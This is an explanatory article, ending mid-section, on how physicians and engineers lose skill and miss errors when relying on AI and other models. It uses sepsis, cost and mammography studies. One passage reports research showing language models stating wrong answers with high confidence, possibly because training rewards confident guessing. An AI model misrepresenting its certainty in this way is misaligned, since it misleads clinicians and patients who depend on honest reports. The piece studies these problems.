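# Skill loss and fragility when professionals rely on machine-generated plans they do not understand

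## What it means to rely on a plan you do not understand

Physicians, engineers, architects and other professionals increasingly work from machine-generated plans. A machine-generated plan is a treatment plan, design, diagnosis or recommended course of action that a computer program produces and a professional must decide whether to act on. The program may be a chatbot, a risk calculator in a hospital's records system or a structural analysis package. Often the professional cannot say how the program arrived at the plan, or in which cases to distrust it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of reliance since the early days of automated control rooms and cockpits. They worry that wrong plans go unnoticed, and that people who rely on such plans lose the ability to work without them, or never gain it.

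Suppose a physician is treating a 74-year-old woman for a blood clot in the leg. She has lost much of her muscle during four months in and out of hospital with another illness. The physician types her age, sex, diagnosis and blood results into an AI tool and asks what to prescribe. The tool returns a standard dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, and a note that her kidneys are working normally. This plan is right for most patients with those numbers, but it is dangerous for her. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and the tool estimated her kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood and kidneys filter out. A high level usually means the kidneys are failing, but this woman has so little muscle that her level stays low even though her kidneys are working poorly. At the standard dose the drug will build up in her blood and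 she may bleed, and nothing in the plan warns the physician of this.

The patient is invented, but the question is ordinary. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) relays an account by Anupam Jena, an internist who studies the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence, a popular AI tool for clinicians. In a typical clinical query, a physician describes a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do.

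This case illustrates most of the subject's main terms. A model's limits of validity are the range of cases, data and conditions within which someone has shown its output to be reliable. Estimates of kidney function from creatinine are reliable in people with ordinary amounts of muscle, which this woman does not have. A failure mode is a characteristic way in which a system goes wrong, in this case by overestimating kidney function in people with wasted muscles. The failure is also silent, meaning that the wrong output comes with no warning and looks like a correct one.

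If the physician signs the order without working out for herself whether the dose fits, she is showing deference, which means acting on a machine's output without forming an independent judgement of it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The patient's visibly thin arms are contrary evidence. If the physician noticed them, ordered a blood test that depends less on muscle and then cut the dose, that would be an override, a decision to reject or change the plan.

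Other terms describe what happens over years. Deskilling is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI" and do not develop those skills themselves. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, told Healthcare Dive that users may also learn a task wrongly. These problems are hidden while the tool is running, so researchers care about unassisted performance, which is how well a professional does the task without the machine. A system is fragile if it performs well in normal conditions but very badly when one part fails or conditions change. A clinic is fragile in this sense if its staff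 do excellent work with the tool and very poor work without it. If many clinics depend on the same faulty component, they can all fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

### Understanding the task, the case and the tool

Not understanding a plan can mean not understanding the task, the case, or the tool. A physician who understands the task can choose the drug, estimate how well the kidneys work, and set the dose herself. If she understands the case, she knows why the plan suits this patient and could tell a colleague which facts about the patient the dose depends on. If she understands the tool, she knows when it is unreliable, for instance that its kidney estimate is misleading for people who have lost muscle.

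Someone can know how to do a task without knowing how the software plans it, or the reverse. A senior physician may be able to set the dose by hand but not know what the software does when a blood result is missing, while a hospital's data scientist may know the software's weaknesses in detail but be unable to treat a patient.

A professional who defers loses her understanding of the case first, and immediately, because deferring by definition means forming no judgement of her own. A physician who has formed no judgement about a dose does not know why it suits the patient, however skilled she is. She can still do the task herself, and if that ability fades, it does so over months or years of disuse. Users often do not know a tool's limits to begin with, and deference makes those limits hard to learn, because a user learns where a tool fails largely by comparing its answers with her own.

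Physicians have long relied on laboratory analysers they could not repair and formulas they could not derive. This reliance is tolerable because somebody knows where these tools fail and tells the people who use them. A physician who knows a tool's limits well can defer to it within those limits and otherwise use her own judgment. With a general-purpose AI tool, often nobody can give her an adequate list of the limits.

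### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation in process plants and on flight decks wears away the skills it depends on. The paper starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means handling abnormal situations, watching the machine, and taking over when it goes wrong.

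Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. Bainbridge gives the example of a simple job, moving a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does it in a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automated process may have become a novice again. He also takes over when something is wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual.

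She made the same argument about knowledge. People quickly recall what they use often, and in her view operators come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the people monitoring them, who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

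If managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking those decisions and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She added that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who generates the actions himself, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training.

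Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper but drew on other people's studies of operators, who often had only seconds or minutes to respond. She conceded at the end that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A physician choosing an anticoagulant usually has that time, so Bainbridge's points about speed matter less in a clinic, but her point about practice seems to apply in full. The physician is also worse off than the operator in one respect. An operator may get an alarm, but the physician gets no warning of a hard case, which looks like the easy ones on the screen.

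### How much professionals use AI, and how capable it is

By late 2026 most US physicians use AI at work, although the exact share depends on what one counts. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, which found that more than half use it daily. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February, has a headline figure of 81%. That includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, while 72% had at least one actual use.

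Much of this use has little to do with plans. In the same survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care. Another 30% figure covers care plans, discharge instructions and progress notes, which the survey grouped together. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Usage logs show how clinicians use AI more precisely than their recollections do. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 paper in *JAMA* on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of 270 million queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, though a language model sorted the queries, so that figure is less precise than it looks. More importantly,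 clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are least equipped to notice that a plan does not suit the patient.

Figures for engineers are patchier. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of US architecture and engineering workers who use generative AI for their job at 63% in early 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The series is volatile, and the share had fallen to that 27% from 36% one quarter before, so it is safer to say that use has roughly doubled since mid-2024, when it was 30%. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported a much lower figure from a global survey of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals by the software company Bluebeam, in which only 27% used AI in their operations. That survey was earlier, covered more countries and asked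 about operations rather than the respondent's own job. In Britain, the Construction Industry Council's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports that 74% of architecture practices use AI, up from 59% in 2025.

Some engineers may not think of themselves as AI users. NCSEA, the US council of structural engineers' associations, found that firms commonly rely on AI built into the tools their engineers already use.

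AI use can also be widespread but shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of US occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations. Members of a profession that counts as an adopter may still do most tasks themselves, and so still get the practice.

The systems perform well on average. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, cites a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, recommending diagnostic tests, and managing cases. That model was released in 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced it. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a contested study in which general-purpose frontier models beat OpenEvidence on benchmarks. Spichak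 also notes a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether any of these tools improve patients' outcomes. High average quality does not solve Bainbridge's problem and probably makes it worse, because a physician who almost never sees a wrong plan has little reason to look for one.

### What health workers fear

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned that over-reliance on AI would cause deskilling. It also found that 74% of doctors and 70% of nurses used AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% and 46% in 2025. The market research firm Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians and 254 patients in mid-March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. The sample is small, and Wolters Kluwer, which sponsored the survey,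 sells an AI product for clinical decisions, as Healthcare Dive noted.

The survey recorded worry about skill loss, but nobody tested these doctors and nurses with the software switched off. The patients surveyed were nearly as concerned, at 68%, though they are in no position to observe whether their doctors' skills are slipping. The responses seem to reflect a widely shared expectation more than anything the respondents had seen happen. Researchers have begun to measure skill loss directly, and Lenharo reports some early results from that separate work.

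Answers about deskilling also depend on whose skills respondents have in mind. Wolters Kluwer asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?" without specifying whose. The American Medical Association asked physicians separately about trainees and about themselves. Seventy percent were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, and 28% felt that way about their own. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians in their first ten years of practice (35%) than among those with over thirty years (21%). Experienced physicians may really be safer, or they may be poor judges of their own decline, and an opinion survey cannot show which.

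Self-confidence is weak evidence for the same reason. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, a companion page to the survey, reports that 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source. The physician with the 74-year-old patient might well have been as confident.

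Even a real loss of skill need not do harm. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner quotes, once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications as well as routine operations.

Reliance becomes dangerous when the technology takes over only the routine work. A plan goes beyond the tool's limits without anyone noticing, and a professional accepts it because it looks like the hundreds of good plans before it. As acceptance becomes a habit, her colleagues stop making plans without the tool and lose the ability to do so, and their trainees never learn. Then, when the tool goes down or a change in patients or data pushes it beyond its limits every day, the clinic's staff can no longer take over.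 If other clinics rely on the same tool, they have no spare expertise to lend.

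## How a model leaves its limits of validity without warning

A model's limits of validity depend on the data or assumptions behind it, the quantity it predicts, and the conditions in which people use it. Developers of a typical medical model collect past cases with known outcomes and choose a target, which is the quantity the model should predict. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its average error on those cases is small. The developers test the model on further cases, often from the same hospitals, and then other hospitals install it. A formula or a structural analysis package has similar limits because it is valid only while its assumptions hold.

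Toma and Yusupov (2026) point out in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that a model's output for a new patient is an expectation calculated from the population in the training data. It is a good guide if the patient resembles that population in the ways that matter. But the software will usually return an answer for anyone whose details fit the input boxes, and it doesn't test for resemblance unless somebody has added a separate check.

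### Four ways to cross a limit

The most familiar way for a model to leave its limits of validity is for someone to use it on a population that differs from the one it was trained on. Children's bones, for example, have growth plates, which adult bones lack. Toma and Yusupov report that classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrist X-rays, raising false alarms on healthy ones. They also cite a systematic review of AI in radiology, in which most algorithms lost at least some accuracy when researchers tested them on outside data. Some had learned the quirks of a particular hospital's images instead of the signs of disease.

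Patients can differ from the population a model was developed on in ways less obvious than age. SCORE2, a European tool, predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its developers calibrated it to the average risk in each of four regions. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* describes Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. A physician in Rotterdam can therefore use the version for the correct region on a patient who falls outside its limits of validity.

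Conditions also change over time, which engineers call drift. A laboratory replaces its analyser, or a new treatment changes who ends up in hospital. The model can also cause the change. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about their own study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Alerts may prompt clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide who had sepsis, so the model can look more accurate than it is. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, detected no drift in the same software over five and a half months. This is only mildly reassuring, because they ran the software without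 showing clinicians its scores, so clinicians could not react to them.

A model can also be trained to predict the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the model on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. When the two differ, the model predicts the proxy, so it can be wrong even about patients who are typical of its training data.

Finally, the model may lack a fact that matters in the individual case. The 74-year-old woman with the blood clot belongs to a population that kidney formulas cover, and the formula is designed to estimate the right quantity, but muscle mass is not one of its inputs. Adding training data cannot fix this, because the software cannot distinguish her from a woman with the same age and creatinine level but ordinary muscle mass.

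### How a good average hides a dangerous minority

Let q be the share of cases that fall outside a model's limits, e_in the error rate inside them and e_out the error rate outside. The overall error rate is

e = (1 − q)·e_in + q·e_out

Suppose a tool gives a wrong plan in 2% of cases inside its limits and 40% of cases outside them, and 5% of a clinic's patients fall outside. Its overall error rate is then e = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039, or 3.9%. A hospital committee would probably be pleased with a tool that is right 96% of the time, but among 1,000 patients it would give 39 wrong plans, 20 of them to the 50 patients outside its limits.

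The overall figure does not show whether errors are concentrated in cases beyond the tool's limit, because a tool that was wrong 3.9% of the time for every kind of patient would have the same score. To find out, somebody has to know where the limit lies and count the cases beyond it separately.

The error rate also depends as much on where the tool is used as on the tool itself. If the clinic's tool moves to a geriatric ward where 30% of patients fall outside its limits, the error rate rises to 13.4% with no change to the software. A validation study that excludes such patients sets q to zero and reports an error rate of 2%. If the developer halves the error rate inside the limits to 1%, the clinic's overall rate falls to just under 3% and users have more reason to trust the tool, even though it is as dangerous as before for the 50 patients outside its limits.

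### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

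The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hospitalization with sepsis scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged hospitalizations that involved sepsis, was 12%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of all hospitalizations, so an alert raised the estimated risk only from 7% to 12%. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, and those are the patients it might have helped.

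Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from what Epic's model was trained to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The original version also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's suspicion. Singh criticised Epic's definition of sepsis as imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not say its calculations were wrong.

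According to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), the clinicians who used the model did not notice the problem because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. A missed case produces no alert for them to remember. A false alarm is also hard to recognise, because a patient who gets antibiotics and never develops sepsis looks like a success. To calculate sensitivity, someone has to list every patient who had sepsis, including those the model missed, and apply one definition to the whole list, which is not done on ward rounds.

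Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, positive predictive value was still only 13% to 26%. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

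The new version also shows how an average can overstate a model's performance in practice. Dutta and colleagues tested it on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and found an AUC of 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 22% of encounters but 74% of the sepsis cases. Some 135,000 emergency visits that ended with the patient going home raise the overall figure, because very few of those patients had sepsis and a model can easily rank them below the very sick.

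Researchers usually judge such a model by the highest score in a patient's stay, but a clinician has to deal with every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model both by patient and by individual prediction, using 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The study used the version without local retraining, which probably made the model look worse. Wong and colleagues, who tested retrained versions and looked 12 hours ahead instead of eight, got 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction.

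### The health-cost algorithm

The clearest case of a wrong target is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to its inputs, outputs and target. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically flagged anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

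At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because it predicted the next year's medical costs, and health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors.

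The algorithm did well at predicting cost, which was its target. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked predicted costs against actual costs would have found little wrong. The error appears only when someone compares the scores with a direct measure of illness. In the formula, e was small because the developer measured errors in predicted cost rather than errors in predicted health, the measure the patients needed.

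Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at identifying expensive patients. Its top 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A separate simulation moved sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is often quoted, but no hospital had achieved it.

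Doctors could correct the scores but corrected very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest patients at each score 26.9%. The doctors had contextual information from each patient's records, but they could not see from a single chart that the ranking of thousands of patients was biased.

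A hospital that suspects its model is predicting the wrong target can test alternatives. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets, and tests it on this same cost problem with a sample of 1,024 patients. The method still requires that someone has recorded a better target than cost.

### Why language models are harder to map

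The sepsis model and the cost algorithm each do one job, so researchers could define a population, a target and a test. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, answers questions about almost anything. Its developer trained it mainly to predict text and then to give answers that people or grading programs rate highly. Nobody can specify the patient population it is valid for, because it was never fitted to one. A hospital applying the error formula would not know q or e_out, and both would change with the questions its staff asked.

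A language model that handles difficult cases well may still fail at simple ones. Users naturally expect otherwise, because a colleague who handles difficult cases well can usually be trusted with simple ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", on which models beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. It also cites research on models that pass tests of a concept and then fail to apply it. Several of the paper's comparisons between humans and machines are already out of date, but the large improvement in models does not mean that their abilities are now even.

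Toma and Yusupov describe a test of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a single CT scan of the head. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. Telling those two apart is a main purpose of such a scan, because the treatments differ fundamentally. When the models graded one another's answers, they disagreed about whether the damage was new or old. One scan can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a system able to write a competent radiology report can get its most important line wrong.

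The wrong report also reads as well as a right one. Older prediction models give a probability with each answer, whereas a language model may give a doubtful answer in fully confident wording, as *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* explains. Users can ask the model to rate its confidence, but the rating helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence are correct.

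Studies of medical questions have mostly found poor calibration. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was never above 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence, with individual models ranging from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* reports that in one condition of a test on breast cancer slides, models were right about half the time, no better than chance, but their average confidence was 67.6 out of 100 and was practically the same for right and wrong answers.

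Researchers can measure a model's confidence without relying on the confidence it states. One method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In earlier work that the breast cancer study cites, this separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.79. Another method is to calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* did this for epilepsy cases and found that confidence rose by 21% when the prompt included worked reasoning by a specialist. A physician who sees a high number therefore cannot tell how much of it comes from the patient's case and how much from the prompt.

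A likely cause of overconfidence, according to Margondai and colleagues, is that developers' training and tests tend to reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Developers can change that, and many of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better. There is little evidence either way. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that overconfidence was common in those that did, particularly in specialties with little data.

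### What can mark a limit

One remedy is out-of-distribution detection, in which a second program warns when a case looks unlike the training data. A simple version records the average of each input in the training data and how the inputs vary together, then uses both to measure how far a new patient is from the average. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the case or withholds the plan. Toma and Yusupov recommend checks of this kind for unusual patients and rare combinations of features.

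Such a detector would probably flag a child's X-ray sent to a model for adults. It would miss the woman with the blood clot because her age, sex and creatinine are all ordinary, and neither the detector nor the dosing tool has data on her muscle mass. It would not have helped with the cost algorithm either, which was wrong about typical patients. Unusual inputs do not always make a plan wrong, so a hospital has to choose between a sensitive threshold that produces many needless warnings and a lax one that misses real problems.

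Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to a list of diagnoses and a hospital wants 90% coverage. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records played no part in training. For each it calculates a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

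P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient is the same sort of case as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces long lists, which are a useful warning.

The 90% figure is guaranteed only if the past cases and the new one are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning they could have arrived in any order without changing the probabilities. A new population or drift in the data breaks this assumption, but the software continues to print "90%" even though the guarantee no longer holds.

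Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. If 5% of cases fall outside a model's limits, coverage of 93% inside them and 40% outside still averages just over 90%. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group of patients it is worried about, provided it can identify those patients and has enough past cases from each group. The guarantee applies only to the target used for calibration, so it does not correct a bad choice of target, such as costs. The method is also harder to apply to language models, because a free-text treatment plan has no fixed list of alternatives to score.

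The least technical remedy is for the developer to write down the conditions of use. Epic advises hospitals that the second sepsis model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues discarded such scores. This limit is precise enough for software to enforce, but it affects many patients. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without the blood count, so the model could not produce a reliable score before the criteria were met. Clinicians need to know this, or they may be reassured by the absence of an alert.

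Documents also cover only the failures that somebody has looked for. The information sheet for Epic's first model gave higher accuracy figures than the model achieved at Michigan. The developer of a general chatbot can list known weaknesses and advise users to check its answers, but that does not tell a physician which answers to check. Even a precise warning, such as "unreliable in patients with low muscle mass", would protect the woman with the clot only if her physician looked at her arms and remembered the warning before signing the order.

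## What clinicians do when the machine is wrong

Automation bias includes errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, as the physician would if she signed the standard order for the woman with the clot. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the software did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the AI left unmarked. A clinician who receives wrong advice can at least check it, but when an alert is missing she has nothing in particular to check.

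### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, and saw suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, which let them control when it was wrong. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

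Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category for a mammogram about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion that overstated how worrying a mammogram was.

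The radiologists did not also read the same mammograms without advice, so the gap between 80% and 20% overstates the harm. Correct suggestions may have raised the 80%, and some radiologists might have misjudged the other mammograms even without advice. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

The share of cases in which a clinic acts on a wrong plan is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong plans that clinicians accept. If they accept 70% of wrong plans, a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases causes 21 mistakes per 100 patients, and one that is wrong in 2% causes 1.4. But the acceptance rate may itself depend on the error rate, because clinicians may become suspicious if they keep seeing errors and stop looking for them if they almost never see one. The experiment therefore shows that even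 very experienced radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing baseline, because its nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) both with and without AI markings. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the marking and 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so it is probably partly luck that the very experienced readers' figure did not change at all.

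### Missing what the software did not flag

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied errors of omission among ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader examined 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 false alarms.

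Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but 39% when using the AI six weeks later.

Eye-tracking showed that readers of those mammograms made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with the AI, down from 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the published paper by Taib and colleagues, who call this "reduced search effort". But the drop is about 6%, which seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may also have looked at a tumour and decided that it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

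False alarms did not worsen readers' performance in the same way. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity, the share that readers correctly passed as healthy, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, although it displayed three prompts. The prompts' low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 may have reassured the readers.

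Both results could also arise from the order of the test. Every reader worked unaided first and with the AI second, so they may have become less willing to call patients back by the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and correctly clear more healthy mammograms. The study also used one company's software, included only six healthy mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, and recruited readers with little experience of AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The fall from 71% to 39% applies to cancers the AI misses, and the number of those in ordinary screening depends on the tool.

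Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should put most effort into avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false alarm. But more prompts would slow readers down. The median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

### Physicians who had learned to question AI

A natural response is to teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes. From June to August 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

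Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or short written descriptions of patients. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know who was in which group graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

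Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only three of the six vignettes contained planted errors, so if the errors affected scores only on those three, the loss on them was about 28 points.

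Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups did so. The errors therefore misled physicians who had chosen to consult the model and had learned that such errors occur.

The trial cannot show whether training works, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. To measure its effect, the researchers would have needed an untrained group that saw the same flawed advice. The course may have prevented almost half the harm, if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, or none of it, if they would also have lost 14. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may be the help that the comparison group got from correct advice on the three altered cases.

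### The same wrong advice from a person

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial measured the effect of wrong information, which misleads physicians whatever its source. The trial cannot rule this out, because all the recommendations came from ChatGPT. To test the objection, a study would need to give physicians the same wrong advice labelled as coming from different sources.

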